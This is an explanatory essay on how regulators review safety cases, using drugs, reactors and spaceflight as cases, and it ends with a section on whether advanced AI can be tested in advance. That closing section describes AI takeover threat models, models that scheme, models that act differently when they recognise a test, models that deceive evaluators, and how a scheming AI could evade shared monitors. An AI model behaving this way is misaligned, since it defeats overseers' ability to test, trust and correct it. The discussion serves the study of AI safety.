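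A drug without a safety action may also have been a false approval whose harm nobody noticed. False refusals don't appear in these figures, because the researchers followed only approved drugs. A regulator can therefore use the studies to estimate how much it is likely to learn after approval, but not how often its reviewers judged the evidence correctly.

### Faults in the argument itself

A reviewer can sometimes find a fault in a safety case just by reading it. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues looked for fallacies in real safety cases and published a classification of them in 2006. Their categories include drawing conclusions from an unrepresentative sample, ignoring available evidence against a claim, and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. De Havilland's fuselage test would fit the first category, because the section tested had already been overloaded.

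The classification shows that real safety cases contain faults a reader can identify without predicting an accident. Nobody knows how many faults the researchers missed, so it can't be used to measure how reliably reviewers find them.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case passed even though many of its hazards were visibly still open. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official report, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was supposed to give independent advice, supported the sign-off, and the Ministry of Defence's project team accepted it. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case largely as paperwork, so better technical knowledge alone would not have fixed the review.

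### Planted errors

Medical journals have tested reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate errors. In an experiment reported in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 errors in the first paper and no more than three in each of the others. Training some of them between papers made little difference.

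William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in the 1990s. About 200 reviewers read a paper reporting an invented drug trial, and 68 per cent of them failed to notice that its results didn't support its conclusions. Regulators make a similar judgment when they decide whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion.

Journal reviewers are usually volunteers who spend a few hours on a paper, while a regulator's staff may spend months on a safety case and can question the applicant. But a safety case may be far longer, and its important errors haven't been planted for reviewers to find. The percentages therefore don't carry over to regulators, but they do show that qualified readers can miss most of the serious errors in a document even when they have all the information they need.

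AI may help reviewers find gaps in a safety case. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in computer code, partly on programs with deliberately inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports. Code is a favourable case, however, because a programmer can often confirm a bug by running the program. A reviewer usually has to work through a safety case's argument to check whether a gap reported by the AI is real.

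### Why finding a gap may be easier

Reviewers can help each other more when they look for gaps than when they estimate a probability. Psychologists call a question a "Eureka problem" if its answer is obvious once somebody finds it, and Rae and Alexander say that estimating a risk is not one. If one expert puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, neither can easily prove the other wrong. But a reviewer who found the record of the Comet section's overload could show it to colleagues. Not every gap is so clear, and Rae and Alexander warn that groups sometimes settle on a wrong answer because it sounds plausible.

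Reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment found about 29 per cent of the major errors in the first paper. If five reviewers each had an independent 29 per cent chance of finding a particular error, the chance that at least one of them found it would be 82 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers, like Knight and Leveson's programmers, tend to miss the same things.

A reviewer needs to find only one serious gap to judge a safety case insufficient, so missing others doesn't change the verdict. Passing a case is harder to justify, because a panel that finds nothing wrong may have overlooked a serious gap. Reviewers can also object to things that aren't faults, so the applicant needs a chance to answer before the regulator refuses the case.

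There is strong evidence that experts disagree widely about small probabilities for chemical plants, where the ASSURANCE teams worked on the same site. There is less direct evidence that their estimates are inaccurate, since the true values are usually unknown. There are good examples of reviewers finding gaps in safety cases, such as ONR's request for more analysis of the Rolls-Royce fuel route, but the measured success rates come from medical papers and are low. None of these studies gave the same reviewers both tasks, so the idea that finding a gap is easier than estimating a small probability rests mainly on the reasoning above.

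## Refusing approval when the evidence looks strong

A reviewer who finds a gap in a safety case still has to persuade the regulator to refuse an applicant whose results look good. The applicant produced most of those results. A drug company, for example, designs, pays for and reports its own trials, and a reviewer who doubts the results rarely has competing data.

*Squawking & Capture*, a think-tank essay from the Cicero Institute, describes a regulator who wants to make the right decision but also wants to impress whoever will later judge her competence. A firm that gets a strict decision can hire lawyers or go to the press, while a firm that gets a lenient one keeps quiet, so she hears far more about her strict mistakes than her lenient ones. If she is right to refuse approval, the accident never happens, and she has nothing to show the people who wanted the product that would prove she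 was right.

Critics of American drug regulation nevertheless think that it refuses too much, and their case starts with a law of 1962.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

Until 1962 an American company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. Amendments passed that year also required proof that the drug worked, and removed the time limit. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated their effect on the supply of new drugs. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model in which the number of new drugs depended mainly on the size of the market. The model predicted about 41 new chemical formulas a year after 1962. Companies had introduced 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, but from 1963 to 1970 they introduced only 16.1. In Britain, which had not passed the law, the number fell much less.

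The fall would have done little harm if most of the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman looked for signs of this in several places and found few. For example, expert committees in California and Illinois, which chose drugs for public medical programmes, were no more likely to list a drug introduced after the law than one introduced before it.

The American Medical Association's drug evaluations fit Peltzman's argument less well. By his deliberately harsh count, they cast doubt on 16 of the 80 drugs they covered from 1960–62 (20 per cent) and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70 (about 10 per cent), though a difference this large could be chance. He calculated that the money patients saved by not buying poor drugs was still small compared with the value of the good drugs they never got. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

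His paper covers the requirement to prove effectiveness, not safety. He also admitted that his method did not suit unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, although he said that a longer study of his had included them and found a higher cost. Most of the missing drugs never reached regulators, because the expense of meeting the new rules kept companies from developing them. Hooper and Henderson (2024) write in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that one of them has advised companies to stop work on drugs for brain cancer, ovarian cancer and haemophilia, in meetings that no regulator attended. The harm from strict regulation therefore includes the loss of good drugs that companies never submitted.

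To Peltzman, the law seemed to harm the patients it was meant to protect, without enriching the drug companies. He ended by puzzling over why he saw no political demand to repeal it.

### Victims nobody can name

Later critics of the FDA attribute this to officials' incentives. If the agency approves a drug that kills a child, reporters can interview the parents and Congress can question the officials. If it holds up a drug that would have saved the child, the parents probably never learn that the drug exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on a website critical of the agency, concludes that officials refuse or delay good drugs to protect themselves. It adds that a bad approval tends to be corrected, because the injuries lead to complaints and a review, whereas a bad refusal can last for years.

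The essay's best evidence comes from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application.

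*FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives less anecdotal evidence of delay. It found that approvals took 20 months on average, 17 of them at the FDA, and that other countries had approved some important drugs sooner. These findings do not establish the motive for the delay, since a careful reviewer with too few staff would also be slow. The essay itself names AIDS drugs as an exception to its rule. AIDS patients were organised and knew which drugs they were waiting for, so the FDA faced criticism for withholding them.

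Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) make a more theoretical objection that applies directly to refusing approval because of a gap in the evidence. They argue that the FDA is too averse to uncertain risks, and that a regulator choosing between two risks of the same expected size should prefer the uncertain one because it offers a chance to learn.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a million patients a year can take either of two drugs. Long experience shows that the old drug seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of them each year, or 10,000 people over ten years. The new drug is equally likely to be harmless or to seriously harm 1 in 500 each year. The regulator approves the new drug, and all the patients switch to it. If it is harmless, nobody is harmed in ten years. If it is harmful, it harms 2,000 people in the first year, the regulator withdraws it, and the old drug harms another 9,000 over the remaining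 nine years. The average of the two cases is 5,500 people harmed, compared with 10,000 if everyone had stayed on the old drug. Even if nobody ever noticed the harm, the new drug would harm 10,000 people on average, the same number as the old one.

The argument's weakness is that its example supplies the average risk. A regulator with a serious gap in the file doesn't know whether the bad possibility is harm to 1 patient in 500 or 1 in 5, or how likely it is. The argument is a good reason to approve a new drug whose worst plausible effects are limited and easy to spot, but a much weaker one when the evidence needed to establish those limits is missing.

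### Reputation and deadlines

According to a review quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Regulator Status*, *Reputation and Power*, by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, starts from the claim that the FDA tries to preserve and extend its reputation. That can make the agency strict or lenient, depending on whether it expects criticism for approving a dangerous drug or for delaying a cure.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) treats approval as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. The regulator learns more about a product the longer it waits, but waiting has drawbacks, and political pressure makes them worse. Pressure can therefore bring forward an approval without changing anyone's opinion of the evidence. The fearful official whom critics describe is possible under this account, but officials can also fear looking too strict, as the FAA's reluctance to ground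 the 737 MAX suggests.

In 1992 Congress introduced drug company fees to fund more FDA reviewers and reduce delays. In return, the agency had to decide nine out of ten applications on time or risk losing the money. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others, and the twelve-month limit fell to ten after 1997.

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals had bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those periods later had more safety problems. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more data. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in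 the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

Both papers studied safety by comparing drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They reported odds ratios, which for rare events are close to how many times more likely the event is in one group than in the other.

| Later event | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
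| New boxed warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 (could be chance) |

FDA staff disputed the 2008 data in a letter to the journal, and two of them also responded to the second paper. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

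Doubtful drugs may instead take longer to review, so that they pile up near the deadline and would have more problems no matter when the FDA approved them. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the number of existing treatments, the drug's priority status and the company's experience, but none of these measures how doubtful a particular application was. Withdrawals are also rare, so the largest odds ratio must depend on only a few drugs.

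Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, offer some independent support. They found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that these drugs are associated with more hospital admissions and deaths. A holiday is less likely than a legal deadline to coincide with the end of a long and difficult review. But the drugs approved before a break could still be the difficult cases, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter either.

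A deadline does not force the FDA to approve a drug. Carpenter and colleagues note that rejecting a drug before the deadline often returns the work to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation. But their data cover only approved drugs, so they can't be used to tell whether rejections also cluster before the deadline. The peak in approvals seems well established, but the harm from it is still disputed.

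### Thalidomide

In September 1960, when Frances Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. The drug looked very safe because people in West Germany had been taking it since 1957, and rats and mice survived huge doses.

Kelsey was not satisfied with the file. According to a pharmacists' society account that Hooper and Henderson quote, the file consisted mostly of anecdotes and testimonials from doctors the company employed. Merrell had also not checked whether rats absorbed the drug. If it passed through them unabsorbed, their survival was no guide to its effect on people who did absorb it. That possibility was a defeater for the animal evidence, and Kelsey could identify it without knowing of any harm.

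The law at the time put her under pressure, because an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. In November 1960 she declared it incomplete, which stopped the clock, and she did the same with later versions. Then she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed numb and tingling hands and feet after months on thalidomide. She asked Merrell about nerve damage and complained that the company had known of such reports without telling her. In May 1961 she reminded Merrell that it bore the burden of proof and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Nobody had yet publicly linked thalidomide to birth defects, but she reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves might also harm a fetus.

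In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, reported that mothers of babies with severely shortened limbs had taken thalidomide. The German manufacturer withdrew it within days, and Merrell dropped its American application the following March. More than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe and Australia, were born with deformities. Hooper and Henderson count 12 victims in the United States, where Kelsey's refusal to approve sales had not stopped Merrell from giving the drug to doctors for supposedly experimental use.

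Hooper and Henderson think Kelsey gets too much credit. They point out that she never rejected the drug, and that the FDA learned of the birth defects when everyone else did. They also repeat a former colleague's story that she had lost some of Merrell's papers and kept asking for more information partly to hide it. That story is second-hand, and it would not explain her questions about nerve damage. Their other points are largely correct but do not count against her judgement of the file, because she didn't need to foresee the birth defects to see that Merrell had not shown the drug to be safe.

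They also doubt that the FDA would have withheld approval indefinitely, and they may be right about this. Merrell might eventually have supplied the absorption study and put a warning about nerve damage on the label. They quote two drug researchers who say that rodent tests of the time would probably have missed the danger to the fetus. The FDA could have received a complete file and still wrongly approved the drug, because nobody then thought to run the tests that would have revealed the danger.

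### Oklo's reactor

In March 2020 Oklo, a Californian company, asked the NRC for a licence to build and run a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. There was a plausible case that it would be safe. It was tiny compared with an ordinary plant and would contain far less radioactive material. Its metal fuel resembled that of EBR-II, an experimental reactor that had run in Idaho for 30 years. In tests in 1986, EBR-II had shut itself down without harm when engineers cut off its cooling pumps at full power.

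Aurora, however, was designed to carry heat from its core through sealed pipes rather than a pool of liquid sodium. The NRC staff wanted to know how Oklo had identified the worst accident that could credibly happen, and how it had decided which parts of the plant mattered for safety. Much of the rest of a review depends on these answers. If an applicant has left out a serious accident, good results on the accidents it did analyse don't show that the plant is safe.

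On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied the application, saying that Oklo had repeatedly failed to give substantive answers on both subjects. The agency did not find that Aurora was dangerous, and Oklo could apply again because the denial was "without prejudice".

Oklo later returned to the NRC with a different reactor. By 2025 Aurora had become a 75-megawatt design cooled by liquid sodium, much closer to EBR-II. In July 2025 the NRC finished an early look at the first part of a new application and found no significant gaps. Oklo held a groundbreaking ceremony in Idaho that September, then moved the plant to a pilot programme in which the Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorises the reactor. In January 2026 Meta agreed to support a 1.2-gigawatt group of Oklo reactors in Ohio.

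At the start of 2026, no Aurora of any size had run. Oklo's commercial success since the refusal shows that investors and customers believe in the company, but not that the 2020 application was adequate. A successful 75-megawatt plant would be some evidence about the fuel and Oklo's competence, but it wouldn't settle whether the 1.5-megawatt one would have been safe. The later review is better evidence about the refusal. The NRC looked at a fuller file and did not raise the same objection, which suggests it had wanted the missing information rather than an excuse to say no.

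### Starliner

NASA's refusal concerned a spacecraft that was already in orbit. On 5 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on its first crewed flight, taking Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a planned stay of about eight days. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters shut down as it approached the station. The crew and controllers got four working again, and Starliner docked.

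Over the summer Boeing collected a lot of reassuring evidence about Starliner. Engineers fired the thrusters in orbit, and 27 of the 28 worked. They also tested a similar thruster in New Mexico and found that heat could make a Teflon seal swell and restrict propellant flow. Boeing said it was confident that the spacecraft could bring the crew home.

The ground tests made NASA's engineers less comfortable because swollen seals did not fully explain the fault. The seals should have kept the flow restricted, yet the thrusters in orbit had recovered. Starliner would need these thrusters to keep it pointed correctly while larger engines slowed it for re-entry, and no one could predict how they would behave if heated again. On 24 August NASA decided to bring the capsule back without its crew, citing this uncertainty and the lack of agreement among its experts.

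Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on 7 September. One of the capsule's own thrusters failed on the way down, but NASA officials said a crew would have been fine. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after more than nine months in space.

One safe landing is very weak evidence that NASA was too cautious. Suppose one engineer had put the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 20. The first would expect a safe landing 99.9 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent. An observer who had thought them equally likely to be right would, after the landing, still give the second engineer about a 49 per cent chance of being right. NASA could also avoid either risk by bringing the crew home on another spacecraft, which made its refusal much easier than one that leaves people with no alternative.

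NASA's investigation is stronger evidence for the decision than the landing is against it. In February 2026 the agency published a report on the flight and classified it as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, even though nobody was hurt. Thruster failures had briefly left the crew without full control of the capsule as it approached the station. The investigators blamed gaps in the testing of the propulsion system and poor leadership at both NASA and Boeing. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's two earlier uncrewed flights. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that inquiries into such problems had often stopped before finding the direct cause, and that NASA would not put another crew aboard until engineers understood the failures and had fully qualified the propulsion system.

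The gap that NASA cited in August 2024 was therefore real and still open 18 months later. The same report is much more critical of the earlier decision to launch. NASA had accepted unexplained thruster failures while Starliner was on the ground, when refusing approval would have further delayed a late and expensive programme. It refused approval only after more thrusters had failed with two people aboard.

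### How a refusal can be vindicated

Kelsey, the NRC and NASA each refused approval because something was missing from the evidence, and none of them claimed to know that the product would fail. They could say what would have changed their minds. Kelsey wanted studies of absorption and nerve damage, the NRC wanted an account of the worst credible accident, and NASA wanted an explanation of the thrusters that matched what had happened in orbit. The applicant could check each of these objections and try to meet it, which it could not do if a regulator said only that a product felt risky.

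Only Kelsey's refusal became famous as a success, and its fame owes a lot to luck. Birth defects vindicated her, but her best evidence was of nerve damage. If thalidomide had caused nothing worse than numbness, few people would know her name, even though her review of the file would have been just as good.

Stories like hers also give a misleading idea of how often refusals prevent disasters. Suppose that regulators send back 200 drug applications with gaps as serious as those in Merrell's, and that four of the drugs are dangerous. If other countries sell all 200, historians will remember the four. Anyone who judges the regulators by those cases will think they were always right about the danger, although 196 of the drugs were safe. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting only the good drugs that arrived late. All 200 applications were still insufficient when the regulators read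 them. Whether it was worth refusing them all depends on how the harm from delay compares with the harm from the four dangerous drugs.

A fairer test would start from every application refused on similar grounds and follow what happened wherever another country approved the product. The list would include the CoStar stent, which Europe approved before the FDA's large trial produced unfavorable results, and the drugs that saved lives abroad while the FDA was still reviewing them. Even this comparison would miss some harms. Doctors noticed thalidomide's effects because such limb defects are normally very rare, and it still took them four years after the drug was first sold in Germany. A drug that slightly raised the number of heart attacks among elderly patients could go unnoticed for much longer.

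The comparison also depends on regulators making different decisions. Kelsey could watch what happened in West Germany because thalidomide was already on sale there. Hooper and Henderson describe foreign patients in this position as canaries in a coal mine, and they object to a system that relies on them. If every country had waited for a complete file, there would have been no disaster, and so no proof that waiting was right. American doctors would have had no earlier cases to learn from if every country had approved the drug on the same day. When a company releases software worldwide in one morning, there are likewise no earlier cases, so a regulator who wanted to hold it back would have only the file as evidence.

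## The argument that advanced AI cannot be decisively tested in advance

A regulator reviewing a new AI model can look at how earlier, weaker models behaved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that once AI becomes powerful enough, no such record can settle whether the next model is safe. They mean superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, including science and military strategy. They make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*.

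### Before and after

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers must align an AI, meaning get it to pursue the aims they intend, before it is able to kill everyone or resist correction.
2. The alignment must still hold afterwards, when the AI does have that ability.
3. Nobody can safely rehearse those later conditions. An AI that can't yet overpower people has no real opportunity to do so, and a capable one will know that.
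4. Good results beforehand therefore don't settle how the AI will behave afterwards. Developers have to infer that from a theory of how its mind works and changes, and they can't test the theory in the conditions that matter without risking everyone's life.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would abuse absolute power by first making him the mock dictator of a town. His good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople would be watching him and could still throw him out.

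A developer might try to fool an AI into believing it could take over, and train it not to do so. According to the supplement, this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. An AI that has built a weapon itself and understands it in detail is in a different position from one whose testers have told it that it has one.

None of this implies that a superintelligence would turn against people. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building one, but that conclusion also requires the premise that AI researchers lack the kind of theory that lets engineers get something right the first time. The supplement accepts that engineers with robust tools and strong predictive theories occasionally succeed on the first try.

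The central point, which Yudkowsky made in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, is that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". A try is critical if failing at it is likely to prevent any further tries. He allowed that people might solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates the argument with examples from spaceflight. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry very well, but no ground test had reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky argues that the step from today's AI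 to superintelligence would change far more than the step from a vacuum chamber to space, and that researchers understand AI far less well than NASA understood the probe.

### The regulator and Mercury's orbit

The supplement also contains a thought experiment about a regulator. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing a delivery to a distant star, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which correctly predict almost everything they test them on, with a few exceptions such as a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. The delivery would fail because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, and the drift is one of the few signs of this that anyone could have seen.

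Yudkowsky and Soares ask how much "spine" a regulator would need to refuse permission because of Mercury. They add that a realistic regulator probably couldn't tell that it still had to refuse. This is partly why they have little hope for an international coalition that would try to build superintelligence carefully, and want everyone to stop instead.

The argument is probably right about Mercury. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for an unknown planet that might be pulling on it, and found Neptune. Mercury strayed from its predicted path too, and some astronomers looked for another planet near it. An astronomer of the time couldn't have known that a missing planet caused the first anomaly and that the second came from a flaw in Newton's theory.

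But the regulator could have refused for a simpler reason. Mercury, the fastest planet, moves at about 47 kilometres a second, and a ship travelling at half the speed of light would go about 3,000 times as fast. The ship would need about 24 per cent more energy than Newton's formula predicts, whereas at Mercury's speed the difference is about two parts in a hundred million. A regulator who knew nothing about relativity could still have seen that nobody had tested Newton's theory anywhere near the ship's speed. That would be enough to call the safety case insufficient, though it would still take courage to say so to scientists with an almost perfect record.

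Speed is a single quantity and easy to measure, but it is much harder to say how far a future AI lies outside the range of models that developers have tested. Most objections to the argument concern that distance.

### Whether failures would grow gradually

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, doubts that there will be a single leap from before to after. In an online discussion of the book, he described a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and already in use. Developers would always be projecting from many earlier models to the next one. In the comparison with Bob, this would be like making him mayor of a real town and then governor of a province before considering him for dictator.

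Barak expects that if alignment were failing, people would see increasingly large failures well before any AI could kill everyone. He thinks it very unlikely that models would hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. In 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, which fits his expectation so far. He doesn't promise a good outcome, because people might explain the failures away, as NASA did with the Shuttle's damaged O-rings, and so miss all of their many chances to fix alignment.

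Barak agrees that if AI models were running much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could do unlimited damage, possibly including extinction. But he objects to treating a takeover as one event, since it would take several abilities that are likely to arrive at different times, in models from competing companies. The supplement answers that any scheme in which several superintelligences police each other would also have to work the first time.

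Others in the discussion replied that an AI's abilities can grow smoothly while its behaviour changes suddenly. One participant imagined an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act only when it estimates that chance at 23 per cent. It makes no attempt for the first 22 days. If the developer can make the AI overestimate its chance by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18 per cent. The developer sees the failure earlier and may learn from it, but only by running an 18 per cent risk of the disaster the test was meant to prevent.

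Barak answered that this assumes an AI that cares only about taking over. He also pointed out that many copies of a model would be running at once, so some might be caught trying to escape even if every copy calculated its chances correctly. This seems a good reply to the example, but it is weaker against AIs skilled enough to avoid detection. Another participant noted that developers can study only the scheming models they catch, which may differ in important ways from the ones they miss.

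Learning from failures also requires a way to correct them. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had designed to receive software updates on Mars. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the lander's battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later update could reach the lander. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that it isn't easy to predict whether major events will raise the alarm about AI. They are more confident that the world isn't prepared to make full use of such events.

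Much of the remaining dispute is about how much people can learn before the first critical try. In the comments under *Irretrievability*, one reader collected earlier objections from the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith, who all stressed that people can learn a lot from failures that don't kill everyone. Christiano accused Yudkowsky of switching between "you have to succeed on the first critical try" and "you can't learn anything beforehand". Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had always been asking whether people would learn enough. That is a fair reading of the 2026 essay, which says that NASA's earlier missions helped Mars Observer get as far as it did.

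Having only one try also doesn't make failure likely. The essay uses France's defences in 1940 as an example of a plan that had to work the first time and didn't, but one commenter pointed out that Germany's attack also had to work the first time, and it did. MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. That figure depends on claims beyond the argument's four steps, such as that developers have no reliable way to give an AI particular goals, so a regulator could accept all four steps and still reject the figure.

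### What "testable in advance" means

A commenter on *The Problem* proposed that, since people always have some earlier evidence, a technology should count as testable in advance when the differences between the test and the real thing are unimportant. Crash tests meet this standard fairly well because the tested cars are nearly identical to those on the road. Satellites are harder to test because no chamber reproduces years of weightlessness and radiation. For superintelligence, the commenter imagined a satellite that runs substantially different software in "test mode" and "launch mode", and that engineers may test only in test mode. An AI that knows whether it has a real opportunity to take over could behave like that satellite. In terms of the criteria for a decisive test, the AI would know that the stakes in the test differ from the real ones.

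Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI, objected in the same discussion that the argument is too general. It isn't enough to say that a safeguard has to work under some condition and that people can test it only without that condition. Another version of this objection is that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tried it there. Shlegeris thinks the ability to take over matters mainly because an AI might be working against its developers, who would then see a problem only if the AI revealed it deliberately or by mistake. If they could be confident that it wasn't working against them, he would see much less reason to expect trouble when it became able to take over.

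Earlier in the discussion, Yudkowsky had made a rough calculation that assumed two dozen things would change between the last safe test and the first dangerous system. People would notice precursors of twelve, and would anticipate another six and deliberately create them in the laboratory. The remaining six would be surprises. If two-thirds of the safeguards survived these surprises and one-third failed, he wrote, everyone would die. Shlegeris saw no reason to expect two dozen changes, since machine learning doesn't normally produce many large jumps of this kind.

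Another commenter objected that the result depends on how the safeguards are combined. Suppose there are three, each with an independent two-in-three chance of surviving the surprises. The chance of success is 8 in 27, or about 30 per cent, if safety requires all three, but 26 in 27, or about 96 per cent, if any one is enough. One might be enough if, for example, several monitors watched an AI's reasoning and an alarm from any of them let the developers shut it down. But independence is hard to justify here, because software versions written by separate teams already tend to fail together, and a scheming AI would have a reason to look for a weakness that all the monitors share.

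A post on Anthropic's alignment blog makes a more hopeful assumption, arguing that if an early AI system with general human-level abilities were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. MIRI's *The Problem* asserts almost the opposite, that many alignment problems don't naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Both could be true, because the Anthropic post is about early systems and MIRI is mostly worried about later ones. A regulator given evidence about early systems would need to check that the developer wasn't using it to support a claim about later ones.

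### A phase shift

Geoffrey Irving takes a position between Barak's and Yudkowsky's. He did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said that superintelligence could arrive in two to three years but might take 10 to 20.

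Irving described the leading companies' plans as a mixture of training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models, and monitoring models closely for bad behaviour. In his view, this could work, but nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the present evidence comes from before that shift.

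Irving's doubts come partly from Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. His team trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and it did this fairly well. But when they then trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems, so the good behaviour hadn't carried over to the new kind of task. Sparrow is a small and old example, and Irving allows that better models may generalise better, but he thinks companies rely too much on such generalisation. He had the same disagreement with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

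Barak would presumably respond to the Sparrow example that the team noticed the poems and could fix the problem. Irving fears a different kind of failure. If an experiment produces a weaker model than its developers hoped, they notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

Irving's nonprofit plans to supply some of the missing theory by combining mathematical models with small experiments designed to imitate problems that arise only above human level. A useful result might be that one family of training methods works despite a particular obstacle while another fails. That would give a regulator something to check in a safety case, though someone would still have to show that the small experiments resembled the real problem.

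### Models that recognise a test

Shlegeris's condition, that the AI isn't working against its developers, is hard to verify because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). A model with hidden aims has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. A clean test record could therefore come from good aims or from skill at recognising tests.

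Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 10 per cent. If a later version recognises 95 per cent of them, they will measure 0.5 per cent, even though the model behaves exactly as before in real use.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. As Feakins and colleagues summarise it, the training cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. But the researchers found that models misbehaved less when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising tests better. In the discussion with Barak, one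 of the study's researchers predicted that as models became more aware and developers trained them against whatever misbehaviour they saw, the measured rate would fall to zero and "seem like progress".

MIRI cites an experiment, published in January 2024, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie to its evaluators so that they would release it. The experiment shows that a model with hidden aims can pass an evaluation, but not that models acquire such aims in ordinary training, because the researchers put the instructions there. MIRI worries that the first models to try to deceive their evaluators will do it badly, and that observers will conclude the behaviour is harmless.

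A reviewer can respond to evaluation awareness without knowing whether a model is scheming, by asking how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did. A low rate of mentions gives only limited reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. A large difference in behaviour would be a defeater for any claim that the test results carry over to real use.

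### How far favourable evidence could go

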